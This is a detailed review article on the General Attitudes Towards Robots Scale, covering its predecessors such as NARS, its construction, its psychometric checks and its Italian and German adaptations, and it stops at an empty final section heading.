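# The General Attitudes Towards Robots Scale (GAToRS) from Michael Laakasuo's group

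## Questionnaires about robots before GAToRS, 2006 to 2021

The General Attitudes Towards Robots Scale (GAToRS) is a questionnaire in which people rate how much they agree with 20 statements about robots. Mika Koverola, Anton Kunnari, Jukka Sundvall and Michael Laakasuo, researchers based in Helsinki, published it in 2022 in the *International Journal of Social Robotics*. It gives four separate scores: comfort around robots, unease around them, hopes about their effect on society, and worries about that effect.

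By the time GAToRS appeared, researchers had been measuring attitudes to robots for more than fifteen years. They relied mostly on one Japanese questionnaire and asked mostly about what people disliked about robots.

### How an attitude scale works

An attitude is a tendency to evaluate something with some degree of favour or disfavour. Koverola and colleagues use this definition, according to the entry *General Attitudes Towards Robots Scale (GAToRS)* (2024) in the HRI Scale Database, an online catalogue of questionnaires for research on human-robot interaction. Researchers can't observe this tendency directly, so they infer it from people's answers to a set of statements, called items.

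Suppose a café owner buys a robot that carries coffee to the tables and wants to know how customers feel about it. The owner writes three items: "The robot makes me nervous", "I don't want the robot to touch me" and "The robot scares me". Customers answer each on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), and the sum of a customer's three answers is their unease score. A fourth item, "I would enjoy chatting with the robot", is worded positively, so the owner must reverse its answers before adding them to the score, turning a 5 into a 1 and a 4 into a 2. This assumes that not enjoying the robot is the same as being uneasy about it. A customer who merely finds the robot dull would therefore get an unease score that is too high.

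Do the three unease items belong together? Cronbach's alpha is the usual check. For a group of $k$ items it is

$$\alpha = \frac{k}{k-1}\left(1-\frac{\sum_{i=1}^{k}\sigma_i^2}{\sigma_T^2}\right)$$

where $\sigma_i^2$ is the variance of the answers to item $i$ (how far they spread around their average) and $\sigma_T^2$ is the variance of the total scores. Say four customers answer the three items with 1, 2, 1; 2, 2, 3; 4, 3, 4; and 5, 5, 4. The item variances are 2.5, 1.5 and 1.5, which add up to 5.5. The totals are 4, 7, 11 and 14, with a variance of 14.5. Alpha is then 1.5 × (1 − 5.5/14.5), or about .93. The totals spread so widely because a customer who agrees with one item tends to agree with the others. Had the answers been unrelated, the variance of the totals would have been about 5.5 and alpha about zero.

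The owner then adds two more items, "The robot will take waiters' jobs" and "The robot will make people lazier". A customer can be calm beside the robot and still worry about the waiters' jobs. Exploratory factor analysis finds such divisions by looking for groups of items that correlate with each other, without fixing the groups in advance. Each item gets a loading on each factor, a number that shows how closely the item follows that factor. In the café, the three items about nervousness would probably load on one factor and the two about society on another.

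A pattern found this way may have arisen by chance in one set of customers, so researchers test it with confirmatory factor analysis. They fix the grouping beforehand, collect answers from new people, and calculate how well the grouping reproduces the correlations in the new data. Two common measures of fit are the CFI, which should be close to 1 (many researchers want at least .90), and the RMSEA, which should be close to 0 (many accept up to about .08).

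Validity is the degree to which a scale measures what it is meant to measure, and none of this establishes it. Three near-copies of one sentence will produce a high alpha even if they measure the wrong thing. To test validity, the owner would have to look outside the questionnaire, for instance at whether customers with high unease scores choose tables far from the robot's route, or whether customers' scores agree with those from another measure of the same thing.

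### The Negative Attitudes towards Robots Scale

Tatsuya Nomura, Tomohiro Suzuki, Takayuki Kanda and Kensuke Kato published the Negative Attitudes towards Robots Scale (NARS) in its standard form in 2006. They wanted to measure what might keep people from interacting with robots that communicate in daily life. The Japanese team drew 13 sentences from a pilot survey of people's opinions and another 20 from two existing measures, discussed the content with experts, and tested the result on 240 university students, according to *Instruments for Measuring Psychological Dimensions in Human-Robot Interaction* (Vagnetti, Camp and colleagues, 2024), a systematic review of 27 questionnaires.

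Fourteen items remained, in three subscales. Six concern situations of interaction with robots ("I would feel very nervous just standing in front of a robot"). Five concern the social influence of robots ("I feel that in the future, society will be dominated by robots"). Three concern emotions in interaction ("I feel comforted being with robots that have emotions", which researchers score in reverse). Only one of the 14 items mentions artificial intelligence, and it groups AI with robots as things that might make judgments.

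The Negative Attitudes toward Robots Scale (NARS) became the default questionnaire. In *Questionnaires to Measure Acceptability of Social Robots*, Krägeloh, Bharatharaj and colleagues (2019) found six questionnaires with published evidence on their measurement properties. They counted 146 citations for the NARS and 94 for the other five combined.

But the NARS subscales are not very consistent. Pochwatko, Giger and colleagues (2015), in *Polish Version of the Negative Attitude Toward Robots Scale (NARS-PL)*, give the original Japanese alphas as .77 for interaction, .78 for social influence and .65 for emotions. In *The persuasive power of robot touch*, Hoffmann and Krämer (2021) gave the NARS to 48 students before a conversation with a small humanoid robot, and the alphas were .71, .60 and .66. Researchers judge such figures by different standards. Vagnetti and colleagues look for .70, Pochwatko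 and colleagues accept anything above .60 for research, and Hoffmann and Krämer describe the range from .5 to .7 as moderate.

Alpha also rises with the number of items, so the three figures from 2021 are hard to compare directly. If the items within a subscale have roughly equal variances, an alpha of .66 from three items implies an average correlation of about .39 between them, while an alpha of .60 from the five social influence items implies only about .23. The social influence items were therefore the least correlated of the three sets, which may be because they cover different topics. They include the item about robots dominating society, one about robots being a bad influence on children, and one about feeling uneasy if robots really had emotions. The last could equally belong to the emotions subscale.

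All three items in that subscale are favourable to robots, and they are the only plainly favourable ones in the questionnaire. One of them, "I would feel relaxed talking with robots", does not mention emotions. The three may correlate partly because respondents treat favourable statements differently from unfavourable ones, in which case the factor would reflect the direction of the wording as much as its subject. The subscale is also the least stable of the three. When the Japanese team gave the questionnaire twice to the same people, the two sets of scores correlated at .54 for this subscale and at .71 and .74 for the others, as Vagnetti and colleagues report.

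Critics have focused mostly on how the items group differently from country to country. In Britain, Syrdal, Dautenhahn and colleagues dropped three items and found three new subscales, as reported in *The Negative Attitudes Towards Robots Scale and reactions to robot behaviour* (2009). In Portugal, four studies with a total of 997 people produced a 12-item version with two factors. One factor covers reactions to robots with human traits such as emotions, and the other covers reactions to dealing with robots. Pochwatko and colleagues could not reproduce the Japanese grouping with 213 people in Poland. Several items loaded on more than one factor, and the third factor had only one item of its own. They removed the same two items as the Portuguese team, "The word 'robot' means nothing to me" and the one about robots dominating society, and found nearly the same two factors. The alphas improved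 to .84 and .79. However, a study of American and international students confirmed the three Japanese factors, with a CFI of .93 and an RMSEA of .08.

The British analysis used data from only 28 people, or two per item, while the HRI Scale Database's checklist recommends ten per item. The Portuguese evidence is much stronger, and the Polish result agrees with it. Pochwatko and colleagues suggest that the Japanese may have a more complex picture of robots than Europeans do because they are more used to them, which is a reasonable guess. After weighing all the studies, Vagnetti and colleagues rated the internal consistency of the NARS as sufficient and its factor structure as insufficient.

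The disagreement matters because researchers used the NARS to compare countries. For *The influence of people's culture and prior experiences with Aibo* (2007), Bartneck, Suzuki and colleagues collected answers from 467 people in seven countries. Such a comparison needs measurement invariance, which means that the scale works the same way in each group, so that a difference in scores reflects a difference in attitude. If "robots with emotions" makes people think of a toy dog in one country and a film villain in another, two people with the same attitude will score differently. Vagnetti and colleagues found a test of measurement invariance for only one of the 27 instruments in their review, a four-item scale for children, and that test compared boys with girls.

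Evidence that NARS scores predict anything outside the questionnaire is mixed. Syrdal and colleagues varied a robot's behaviour as their 28 participants interacted with it, and found meaningful correlations between the new subscales and how participants judged that behaviour. Strait, Floerke and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding the Uncanny*, showed 72 people photographs of 60 robots and humans, recorded how eerie each one seemed, and let viewers end an encounter early by pressing a button. Very humanlike robots provoked aversion, but NARS scores were not significantly related to it. An immediate reaction to an almost-human face may have little to do with a person's considered view of robots, in which case no attitude scale would have predicted it. This explanation is at least as likely as a failure of the scale.

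### The other questionnaires

The same Japanese team also published the Robot Anxiety Scale in 2006, which is narrower than the NARS. According to the HRI Scale Database's entry *Robot Anxiety Scale (RAS)* (2024), the team defines robot anxiety as anxiety or fear that keeps people from interacting with robots able to communicate, especially one to one. The 11 items cover three worries: whether the robot can follow a conversation, how it will move, and how to answer it. In the original sample of 400 students, the alphas ranged from .80 to .84, higher than those of the NARS. The scale has no items about enjoying a robot's company or about robots in society.

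The Frankenstein Syndrome Questionnaire of 2012 covers positive as well as negative attitudes. Nomura, this time with British colleagues, collected opinions about humanoid robots from students in Japan and the United Kingdom, turned them into 30 items and put these to 1,000 Japanese adults online. Factor analysis gave four groups: general anxiety, apprehension about social risks, trust in the developers, and expectations for daily life. Vagnetti and colleagues count twice as many negative items as positive ones, with 18 under anxiety and risk and nine under trust and expectation. The questionnaire is also about humanoid robots only, so it is of little use for studying attitudes to other kinds, such as warehouse robots or robotic lawnmowers.

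Ninomiya and colleagues approached robots as something to have at home in their Multi-dimensional Robot Attitude Scale of 2015. Its 49 items form 12 subscales, including familiarity, interest, utility, appearance, cost and control, and several of these are favourable to robots. The scale largely leaves out the possible effects of robots on employment and on relations between people. The respondents were young adults in Japan, China and Taiwan, with average ages between 22 and 24, and the paper does not define "attitude". At 49 items, the scale is also long for a survey that has to measure other things.

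In 2012, the European Commission had nearly 27,000 people across the European Union interviewed for a special Eurobarometer on robots. The survey dealt mainly with robots' place in society and covered hopes as well as fears. One of its statements, that robots are necessary because they can do jobs too hard or too dangerous for people, reappears almost unchanged in GAToRS. But the Eurobarometer was an opinion poll that reported answers question by question, and it had no tested subscales for other researchers to use and score.

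### Many tools for fear, few for hope

Koverola and colleagues pointed out that researchers had many tools for measuring fear of robots and few for measuring hope. Reversed items do not fill this gap. A low NARS score means that a respondent reports little dislike, so an enthusiast and a person who has never thought about robots can both score low. A scale of negative attitudes also cannot capture the mixed attitude of a café customer who enjoys being served by a robot but expects it to put the waiters out of work.

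Researchers who wanted to measure positive attitudes towards robots had to make their own measures. In *Impacts of a Care Robotics Project on Finnish Home Care Workers' Attitudes* (2020), the research team could measure negative attitudes with a Finnish version of the NARS, but had to assemble a measure of positive ones from earlier studies of care robots. They tried it out in eight group interviews with care workers and on 15 nursing students, and ran a factor analysis on the answers. When a measure is made for one project, it is hard to compare its respondents with those in other studies.

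Laakasuo's group in Helsinki came to robots from moral psychology. They study how people judge new and sometimes imaginary technologies, and the GAToRS paper cites two of their studies on mind upload, the hypothetical copying of a person's mind from the brain to a computer. In the first, from 2018, people familiar with science fiction tended to approve of the idea, while people prone to sexual disgust tended to condemn it. The second, from 2021, linked approval to Machiavellianism, a readiness to manipulate others for one's own ends. Such research compares people's views of a technology with their personality and tastes, usually in one long online survey, to study both why people welcome it and why they recoil from it. Doing the same for robots required a scale that was short enough to fit in a survey with other measures and that measured approval separately from disapproval.

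## How GAToRS was built and tested, 2022

Koverola and colleagues wanted separate scores for hope and fear because they think the two are different in kind. Günther (2024), in *Assessing attitudes towards autonomous mobile robots in hospitals*, retells their argument with the example of cars, which a person can enjoy for their speed while worrying about accidents and pollution. On a single scale from fear to hope, someone with a great deal of both would score in the middle, next to someone with little of either. These two people may behave quite differently, since some actions depend on fear alone, some on hope alone and some on both.

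They also divide attitudes into personal and societal ones. At the personal level, someone may love the idea of playing with a robot, or shrink from it, without really knowing why. At the societal level, someone may worry about unemployment or hope for fewer traffic accidents. Together the two divisions give four scores: P+ and P− for the personal level, and S+ and S− for the societal level.

### From the item pool to the final version

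The first items came from three existing questionnaires: the NARS, the Frankenstein Syndrome Questionnaire and the 2015 Robot Perception Scale. The researchers crowdsourced the rest from Facebook groups for science fiction fans and others for people interested in robotics, according to Wasielewska's Polish doctoral thesis, *Perspektywa człowieka w interakcjach z robotami społecznymi* (2025). These people had presumably thought about robots more than most, so they were a good source of ideas but not a cross-section of the public.

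Some borrowed items serve a different purpose in GAToRS. Researchers reverse-score the NARS item about feeling relaxed while talking with robots, but in GAToRS it counts towards comfort. Other items hardly changed. The NARS item about feeling very nervous "just standing in front of a robot", which Hoffmann and Krämer quote, became one about feeling very nervous "just being around a robot".

Koverola and colleagues then gave three successive versions of the scale to 135, 801 and 609 people and ran an exploratory factor analysis on each. Researchers usually drop an item from such an analysis if it loads weakly on every factor, or if it loads on two at once, which makes the factors harder to tell apart. The first sample was too small for more than a rough sorting of the items. If two items correlate at .40 among 135 people, the correlation in the wider population could plausibly be from .25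 to .53. With 801 people, the range narrows to .34 to .46.

The final version went to a further 477 people for a confirmatory factor analysis. The model behind such a test is strict. Each item may load only on its own factor, though the four factors may correlate with one another. Twenty items have 190 correlations among them, and the model must reproduce all of these from 26 numbers: 20 loadings and six correlations between factors. If items $i$ and $j$ belong to the same subscale, their predicted correlation is

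$$r_{ij} = \lambda_i \lambda_j$$

where $\lambda$ is an item's loading. If they belong to different subscales, it is

$$r_{ij} = \lambda_i \lambda_j \phi$$

where $\phi$ is the correlation between the two factors. Suppose that both loadings are .7 and the factors correlate at .5. The model then predicts a correlation of .49 within a subscale and about .25 across subscales. If "I can trust a robot" turned out to correlate as strongly with "Robots can make life easier" as with the other P+ items, the model would fit badly.

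Koverola and colleagues treated this last step as the validation of the scale. But a good fit shows only that four factors describe the answers adequately. A five-factor model might describe the same answers better, and the content of the P+ items gives some reason to suspect that it would.

The HRI Scale Database rates the paper 100%, with a tick for each of the 13 points on its checklist. Among other things, the paper reports the full initial set of items, the loadings of all items and the reasons for removing some. The ticks record that the authors took and reported these steps, so a paper with mediocre results could earn them too. One tick is a little generous, because the checklist requires ten people per initial item, and 135 people would be enough for only 13 items, fewer than the finished scale has. The 801 people in the second round would have been enough for 80.

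The preprint made bolder claims than the published version. Its abstract says that the scale reliably produces the same factor structure in different samples and allows research across cultures "without context dependency". The published abstract makes neither claim, and the published title drops the word "versatile". This caution was justified, because finding the same four groups of items in two countries would not be enough to establish measurement invariance.

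### The 20 items

| | Positive | Negative |
|---|---|---|
| **Personal** | **P+** Can trust the developers of robots; developers will consider users' needs and feelings; can trust a robot; would feel relaxed talking with one; could befriend robots if they had emotions | **P−** Uneasy about a job using robots; fear that a robot would not understand my commands; robots scare me; very nervous just being around one; don't want one to touch me |
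| **Societal** | **S+** Needed for jobs too hard or dangerous for people; can make life easier; free people for more meaningful tasks; should be first choice for dangerous tasks; good for society because they help people | **S−** May make us even lazier; will take away jobs; will encourage less contact between humans; robotics needs close monitoring; unregulated use can lead to upheavals |

Every subscale has five items, which the preprint describes as "aesthetically pleasing" and lists among the scale's attractions. The equal length also makes the four alphas directly comparable. However, people's hopes and fears may not divide evenly into groups of five, so a fixed number may force researchers to keep a doubtful fifth item in one subscale or drop a good sixth from another.

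The personal and societal items also differ in grammar. Nine of the ten personal items contain "I" or "me", and only one of the ten societal items does. No item specifies a kind of robot, and the two sets probably bring different machines to mind. A respondent who reads about talking with a robot or being touched by one is likely to picture something roughly human in shape, while dangerous jobs suggest a mechanical arm in a factory or a vehicle that clears mines. So personal and societal answers may separate in a factor analysis partly because people were thinking about two kinds of robot. The paper's explanation, that feelings about one's own encounters differ from views about society, is still the more natural one. A study could test between the two explanations by showing all respondents the same robot first and checking whether the factors remain.

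The S+ items cover a narrow range of societal hopes. Two of the five are about dangerous work and a third is about routine tasks. None mentions medicine, care for old people or company for the lonely. S+ therefore mostly measures whether people want to hand unpleasant work to machines, which few people object to. The negative items don't mention privacy, weapons or accidents.

All 20 items mention robots or robotics and none mentions artificial intelligence (AI), although Koverola and colleagues open the preprint by predicting that robots and AI will soon occupy nearly every niche in society. Most of the societal items, such as those about robots making us lazier or taking away jobs, would still make sense with "AI" in place of "robots". Several personal items would not, such as the one about being touched, because a chatbot can't touch anyone. The societal scores are therefore more likely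 than the personal scores to resemble attitudes to AI, but this is a guess until the same people answer both the robot and AI versions.

### How consistent the subscales are

The published alphas run from .74 to .84, as Friese, Klebbe and Heimann-Steinert (2026), in *Nurses' Evaluation of a Service Robot for Inpatient Care*, report. As with the NARS, average correlations between items are easier to interpret. For $k$ items with roughly equal variances, the average correlation $\bar{r}$ is

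$$\bar{r} = \frac{\alpha}{k-(k-1)\alpha}$$

For a five-item subscale, an alpha of .74 implies an average correlation between items of .74 / (5 − 2.96), or about .36. An alpha of .84 implies .84 / (5 − 3.36), or about .51. In the confirmatory model, the correlation between two items in the same subscale is the product of their loadings, so typical loadings would be about .60 and .72, respectively.

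The same calculation for the original Japanese NARS gives .36 for the interaction subscale and .41 for social influence. The least consistent part of GAToRS is about as consistent as the NARS interaction items, and the most consistent part is clearly better. On this measure GAToRS is a modest improvement, and its main advantage is that it also covers hopes. A correlation of .36 isn't necessarily a fault, because a subscale about society has to cover jobs, idleness and human contact. A correlation of .8 between answers to such different questions would suggest that respondents weren't reading them.

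### A scoring example

Suppose a respondent answers on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree), the format Günther used. In the order of the table, the answers are:

- P+: 4, 4, 2, 2, 2, an average of 2.8
- P−: 5, 4, 5, 5, 6, an average of 5.0
- S+: 7, 6, 6, 7, 6, an average of 6.4
- S−: 5, 6, 6, 7, 6, an average of 6.0

This person does not want robots nearby and worries about them, but still expects them to benefit society a good deal. They would probably support a city council's plan to use robots in its sewers, but not a care home's plan to have robots wash its residents.

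Now suppose a researcher wants one number for "attitude to robots". The researcher reverses the negative scores by subtracting them from 8, which turns 5.0 into 3.0 and 6.0 into 2.0, and then averages all four:

$$\frac{2.8 + 3.0 + 6.4 + 2.0}{4} = 3.55$$

The result is a little below the midpoint of 4 and looks like mild indifference. A hobbyist who builds robots at home but thinks they will do society more harm than good could score 5.0 on P+, 3.0 on P−, 2.2 on S+ and 6.0 on S−. The hobbyist's average is also 3.55, though the two disagree about almost everything except the worries.

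Small differences between one person's scores mean little. If scores in a sample have a standard deviation of 1.2 points, an alpha of .74 implies a typical measurement error of 1.2 × √(1 − .74), or about 0.6 points, and an alpha of .84 implies about 0.5. This respondent's hopes and worries differ by 0.4 points, which is less than either error, but comfort and hopes differ by 3.6, which is far more. GAToRS was designed for surveys of hundreds of people, whose average scores are much more precise.

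High scores on both S+ and S− could also come from a tendency to agree with any statement. All the items in a subscale are worded in the same direction, so a respondent with this tendency will score high on all four subscales and appear to have strongly mixed feelings. The respondent in the example disagreed with three of the P+ items and so does not fit this pattern. The same check is worth making in real data before reporting that many people have mixed feelings about robots, since the scale was built to detect such feelings.

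### What the items ask about

The authors define P+ as comfort and enjoyment around robots, but none of its five items asks directly about enjoyment, and two are about the people and organisations that develop robots. A person could feel at ease with a robot dog while distrusting the company that sells it. In the Frankenstein Syndrome Questionnaire, trust in developers formed a separate factor.

In the scoring example, the respondent gave the two developer items a 4 each and the three items about robots themselves a 2 each, so leaving out the developer items would lower the score from 2.8 to 2.0. Real answers can diverge more widely. In *Integrating collaborative robots in manufacturing, logistics, and agriculture*, experts answered a version of GAToRS about robots that work alongside people. The two developer items each averaged 4.15, apparently out of 5, while the item about befriending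 a robot with emotions averaged 2.42.

This gap does not prove that the items measure different things. Befriending a robot is a stronger commitment than trusting its maker, but the same people may still score higher on both items. Checking whether the two developer items correlate with each other much more than with the other three would settle the question. Even if they don't, anyone who reads a P+ score as comfort should look at the separate items first, especially in a study where participants may have strong opinions of particular companies.

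The S− subscale has a similar problem with "Robotics is one of the areas of technology that needs to be closely monitored". An engineer who builds surgical robots and likes them could strongly agree. They could also agree with the item about unregulated use, since it describes what could happen without rules, whether or not they expect there to be any. Someone who wants good regulation more than they dislike robots might give these two items a 7 and the other three a 3. They would score 4.6, above the midpoint, without agreeing that robots will make people lazy, unemployed or lonely.

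Koverola and colleagues call the societal hopes and worries "rational", in contrast to the comfort and unease of the personal level. "Societal" describes these subscales accurately without that adjective, which the items can't support because they record only how far someone agrees. One respondent may agree that robots will take jobs after reading labour statistics, and another may give the same answer after watching a film. One of the societal items even begins "I am afraid that". Personal answers can also be well founded, since a factory worker who has seen a robot arm injure a colleague has an excellent reason for not wanting a robot to touch them. To show that the societal answers are more rational, researchers would have to ask people for their reasons, or give them new evidence about, say, employment and see whether the societal answers change more than the personal ones.

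Laakasuo's group concedes that the boundary between personal and societal attitudes is not always clear. For example, the item about being given a job with robots is meant to measure one's own unease, but someone who fears for jobs in general could easily answer it with that in mind. The group's data partly address this concern, since a model that assigns each item to a single factor fit well enough for them to accept it in a sample of 477 people. The model does not require the factors to be independent. Günther, who later adapted the scale to hospital robots, found correlations among the four dimensions similar to those in the original study.

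### Checks against other answers

Günther lists four statements that Koverola and colleagues added outside the scale to test whether its scores relate to anything else. One was "Generally speaking, I have a positive view of robots", and the others were about personal experience of using robots, interest in science and technology, and familiarity with robotics. According to Wasielewska, the 2022 study also used the Science Fiction Hobbyism Scale, an earlier questionnaire from Laakasuo's group that measures how much science fiction people consume and how much they take part in its fan culture.

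A correlation with the first statement is only weak evidence of the scale's validity, because the statement is close in meaning to the S+ item "Robots are a good thing for society, because they help people", and respondents answer both in the same questionnaire. The lack of a correlation would be a serious problem, however. The statements on interest and familiarity overlap less with the scale's items, so they are more informative, though it is less obvious what they should predict. Someone who knows robotics well may be less nervous around robots and more worried about unregulated ones.

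Only the statement about experience concerns people's past behavior. If people who have used robots score higher on P+, using robots may have made them comfortable, or they may have sought robots out because they were already comfortable. A stricter test of P− would be to put respondents in a room with a robot and measure how close they let it come.

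## Independent checks and translation, 2023 to 2026

Koverola and colleagues tested their own scale in the 2022 paper. Other researchers have since rated that paper, translated the items and reworded them for one kind of machine. Their results support the personal half of GAToRS better than the societal half.

### Two assessments of the 2022 paper

The 2024 reviewers judged the factor structure of GAToRS sufficient and that of the NARS insufficient. In the final sample of 477 Finns, the four-factor GAToRS model had a CFI of .91 and an RMSEA of .058. Both meet the usual standards, though the CFI only just does. The TLI, an index related to the CFI, was .896, just below the standard of .90.

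The reviewers were less satisfied with the content of the items. They found no evidence that anyone had asked respondents whether the statements were clear or whether something important was missing. They also called the correlations between GAToRS and the NARS mixed, because they had expected all of them to exceed .5 and the values ranged from .2 to .8. This criticism is partly unfair, because if hope is more than the absence of fear, S+ should correlate only weakly with a measure of negative attitudes. A correlation of .2 between the NARS and P− would be a problem, however. The reviewers also complained that the team had not said in advance which correlations it expected, which is a fair criticism because almost any pattern can be explained afterwards.

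The rating of 100% in the HRI Scale Database comes from a simpler procedure, which Saad, Roesler and colleagues (2026) describe in *The human-robot interaction scale database*. For each of 53 scales, at least two trained raters independently answered 13 yes-or-no questions about the paper that introduced the scale, then discussed their differences until they agreed. The ratings range from 15% (two points out of 13) to 100%.

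To see how far the ratings depend on the rater, Saad and colleagues compared the raters' answers for 30% of the scales. The raters agreed about 85% of the time, with a mean Cohen's kappa of .72. Kappa corrects for agreement by chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

where $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement that chance alone would produce, here about .46. Agreement of 85% means that two raters typically differed on two of the 13 questions, which are worth 15 percentage points. Discussion settled these differences, but a gap of 15 points between two scales still shouldn't count for much.

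Most of the disagreements were about interpreting a scale's construct, such as whether the items match the authors' definition of what they measure. GAToRS received a tick on this point even though P+ has no direct question about enjoyment. Without this tick and the generous one for sample size, its rating would be 85%.

A paper also gets its point for an analysis if its authors misread the result, but the raters then add a comment. The GAToRS entry has no such comment. A scale can get all 13 points even if nobody has given it to the same people twice or compared it across countries. Saad and colleagues advise against choosing a scale by its rating alone. Their example is the highest-rated scale of trust in robots, which has an item about whether a gripper would drop the components, so it would be of little use in a hospital.

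### The Italian version

For *The General Attitudes Towards Robots Scale (GAToRS)*, Carradore, Artioli and Sarli (2024) translated the English items into Italian and gave them to 302 health care workers. They used a non-probability sample, meaning one not drawn at random, so its average scores can't be generalised to all Italian health care workers or to Italians as a whole. The way the items group together usually depends less on who takes part.

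After an exploratory and a confirmatory factor analysis, Carradore and colleagues recommended dropping the statement that robotics needs close monitoring. That leaves 19 items, four of them in S−.

The loss of this item fits the suspicion that people can want robots monitored without thinking badly of them. Health care workers may be especially likely to feel this way, since they are used to close supervision of drugs and medical devices. If nearly everyone agrees with a statement, the answers vary little and can't correlate strongly with anything else. Suppose the other four S− items correlate at .45 with one another but at only .20 with the monitoring item. Dropping that item would then raise the subscale's internal consistency (alpha) from .73 to .77.

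Dropping the item also changes what a score means. The respondent who gave the two items about oversight a 7 and the other three a 3 scored 4.6 on S−, but would score 4.0 on the Italian version. To compare Italian worries with Finnish ones, a researcher would first have to recalculate the Finnish scores without the item.

The Italian study can't show whether the item would fail again with other people, because both factor analyses used the same sample. Any chance correlations that shaped the grouping of items would also help it pass the test. A good fit is therefore weak evidence that the grouping would hold for new respondents, though a poor fit would still show that it did not describe even the data it was based on. Researchers can avoid the problem by exploring one half of the sample and testing on the other, but here that would leave only 151 people in each half, hardly more than the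 135 in the first round of the original study. Carradore and colleagues rightly call their validation preliminary.

### Why a translation is not enough to compare countries

For *Using Focus Group Interviews to Examine Biased Experiences in Human-Robot-Interaction* (2023), researchers translated GAToRS into German and had several colleagues translate the items back into English. Back-translation is a common check that would reveal an error such as "uneasy" becoming "terrified". But it won't reveal whether people use a German word more readily than an English word with the same dictionary meaning.

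Suppose a Finn and an Italian are equally uneasy around robots, but two of the five P− items sound milder in Italian. The Italian agrees one point more strongly with each of those items and so scores 0.4 points higher on P−. If every Italian does the same, Italians will appear to fear robots more than Finns do. The error won't show up in alpha, because adding a point to everyone's answer changes neither the variances nor the correlations. For the same reason, separate factor analyses in the two countries could produce identical loadings and an excellent fit.

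To detect the error, researchers have to analyse both countries together and include the average answers. They treat a person's answer $x$ to an item as

$$x = \tau + \lambda\eta + \varepsilon$$

where $\eta$ is the person's attitude, $\lambda$ is the item's loading, $\varepsilon$ is everything else that affects the answer, and $\tau$ is the item's intercept, the answer to expect when $\eta$ is zero. In the example, the two milder items have higher intercepts in Italy.

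A test of measurement invariance usually has three steps. Researchers first check that the same items group together in both countries. Then they require equal loadings, and finally equal intercepts as well, checking each time whether the model fits noticeably worse. They can read a difference in average scores as a difference in attitude only if the equal intercepts hold. If only the equal loadings hold, they can still compare how the attitude relates to something else, such as age, within each country.

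The 2024 reviewers found no such test of GAToRS. The Italian result suggests that the full scale might fail at the first step, though the 19 remaining items could still pass.

### Rewording the scale for hospital robots

Günther changed the subject of the questionnaire as well as its language. The thesis replaces "robots" with "AMRs" (autonomous mobile robots), the self-driving carts that carry food, drugs and linen around hospitals. Günther dropped the statement about feeling relaxed while talking with a robot, which did not suit a cart, but kept the statements about being touched by a robot and befriending a robot that has emotions. Günther changed some societal items further, for instance turning the worry about less interaction between humans into one about less interaction between caregivers and patients.

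The survey collected 114 valid responses, mainly in Germany, from people in waiting rooms and from fellow students, family and friends. Respondents could answer in German or English. In the exploratory factor analysis, all nine remaining personal items loaded on the factors to which Koverola and colleagues had assigned them, but only five of the ten societal items did. The items about making life easier and handing over routine tasks loaded on the comfort factor instead, and the one about laziness loaded on the unease factor. Two others, one about jobs and one about robots being good for society, fitted no factor well. Only the two items about hard or dangerous work remained on the factor for societal hopes.

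Günther concludes that the adapted scale reproduced the four dimensions. This is fair for the personal dimensions but overstates the result for the societal ones.

The result also fits the possibility that personal and societal items separate because they make people think of different robots. Günther's respondents all saw a picture of the same cart before they answered, and the separation became less clear. However, the study had only 114 responses, or six per item, a common rule for choosing the number of factors suggested five rather than four, and the rewording alone may have moved some items to different factors.

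The monitoring item, which Carradore and colleagues dropped, and an item about unregulated use loaded most strongly on Günther's factor for societal worries. The Italian and German results are easier to reconcile if S− covers two topics, a demand for oversight and a prediction of harm. The monitoring item will fit well and the laziness item badly when the demand for oversight dominates the factor, but the monitoring item will fit worse than the others when predictions of harm dominate. A larger study could test this by fitting a model with five factors instead of four.

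Günther also checked the adapted scores against other answers in the survey. Together the four scores explained 65% of the variance in whether respondents said they would mind interacting with an AMR in hospital, but only 10% in their interest in science and technology. So the scores reflect more than a general enthusiasm for technology. The 65% is less impressive than it looks, because the scale's questions about nervousness around AMRs overlap heavily with the hospital question.

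Saad and colleagues count a modified scale as a custom one, which has no validation of its own until somebody tests it. They also recommend keeping the original response format. In this field, 815 of the 889 conference papers from 2015 to 2021 that used scales used custom ones. Rewording makes it clear which machine the questions are about, but Günther's P+ score, from four items about carts, is not comparable with one from five items about robots in general. Scores from a version that replaced "robots" with "AI" would not be comparable with the original either.

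### Two newer scales

Spatola, Wudarczyk, Nomura and Cherif published the Attitudes Towards Robots Measure (ARM) in 2023. Nomura had previously led the team that developed the NARS. The ARM combines material from earlier scales. The HRI Scale Database rates it at 77% because the paper does not list all the initial items or report loadings for every item, and the sample was too small for the number of initial items.

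The measure has 15 items in three groups: anxiety, acceptance and anthropomorphism (the tendency to see human qualities in robots). The database's list repeats two of the anxiety items under anthropomorphism, probably by mistake. The acceptance items are largely about life with a robot at home, such as wanting to boast about owning one. GAToRS has no items on ownership, or on whether robots will have a sense of humour or be more than machines, which the anthropomorphism items cover. Those beliefs are predictions about robots rather than judgments for or against them, so they are not attitudes under Koverola and colleagues' definition. They may still help to explain attitudes, since someone who expects a robot to have a sense of humour may be more willing to talk with it.

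Unlike GAToRS, the Attitudes Towards Robots Measure has no items about employment, dangerous work or regulation. It also combines personal unease and societal worry, which GAToRS keeps apart. Its item about humanoid robots reducing interaction between humans is almost identical to an S− item, but it belongs to the same subscale as "I don't know why, but humanoid robots scare me". This grouping is another reason to doubt that the two kinds of negative attitude are clearly distinct, though it may be partly due to the wording. Most of the anxiety items begin with being afraid or concerned, which could make a worry about society seem more like a personal fear.

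*Development and Validation of the Attitudes towards Social Robots Scale* (Niewrzol and Ostermann, 2024) presents a scale with more personal questions. Psychology students in a class on test construction proposed the items, and a panel of five experts reviewed them. In 2018, 214 people answered the eight items of the final scale. Four items are about robots as helpers, for example as a nurse in the respondent's old age or a carer for their children. The other four are about robots as equals, including whether conscious robots should have rights and whether the respondent would consider marrying a robot.

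The alphas are .92 for the four helper items and .77 for the four equality items, which imply average correlations between items of about .73 and .45. The helper items therefore correlate with each other far more strongly than the items in any GAToRS subscale do, and they give a precise score on a narrow topic. This is an advantage over GAToRS for studying whether people would accept care from a robot, since GAToRS has no item about care.

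Niewrzol and Ostermann's scale has no negative items and none about society. They tried a ninth statement, that even conscious robots would remain machines and second-class beings, but left it out. Respondents tended to disagree with the items, and without negative items a low score can come from either fear of robot nurses or a preference for human ones. P− would help distinguish the two, so researchers studying care robots could reasonably use its five items together with the four helper items.

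## What studies using the scale have found, 2023 to 2026

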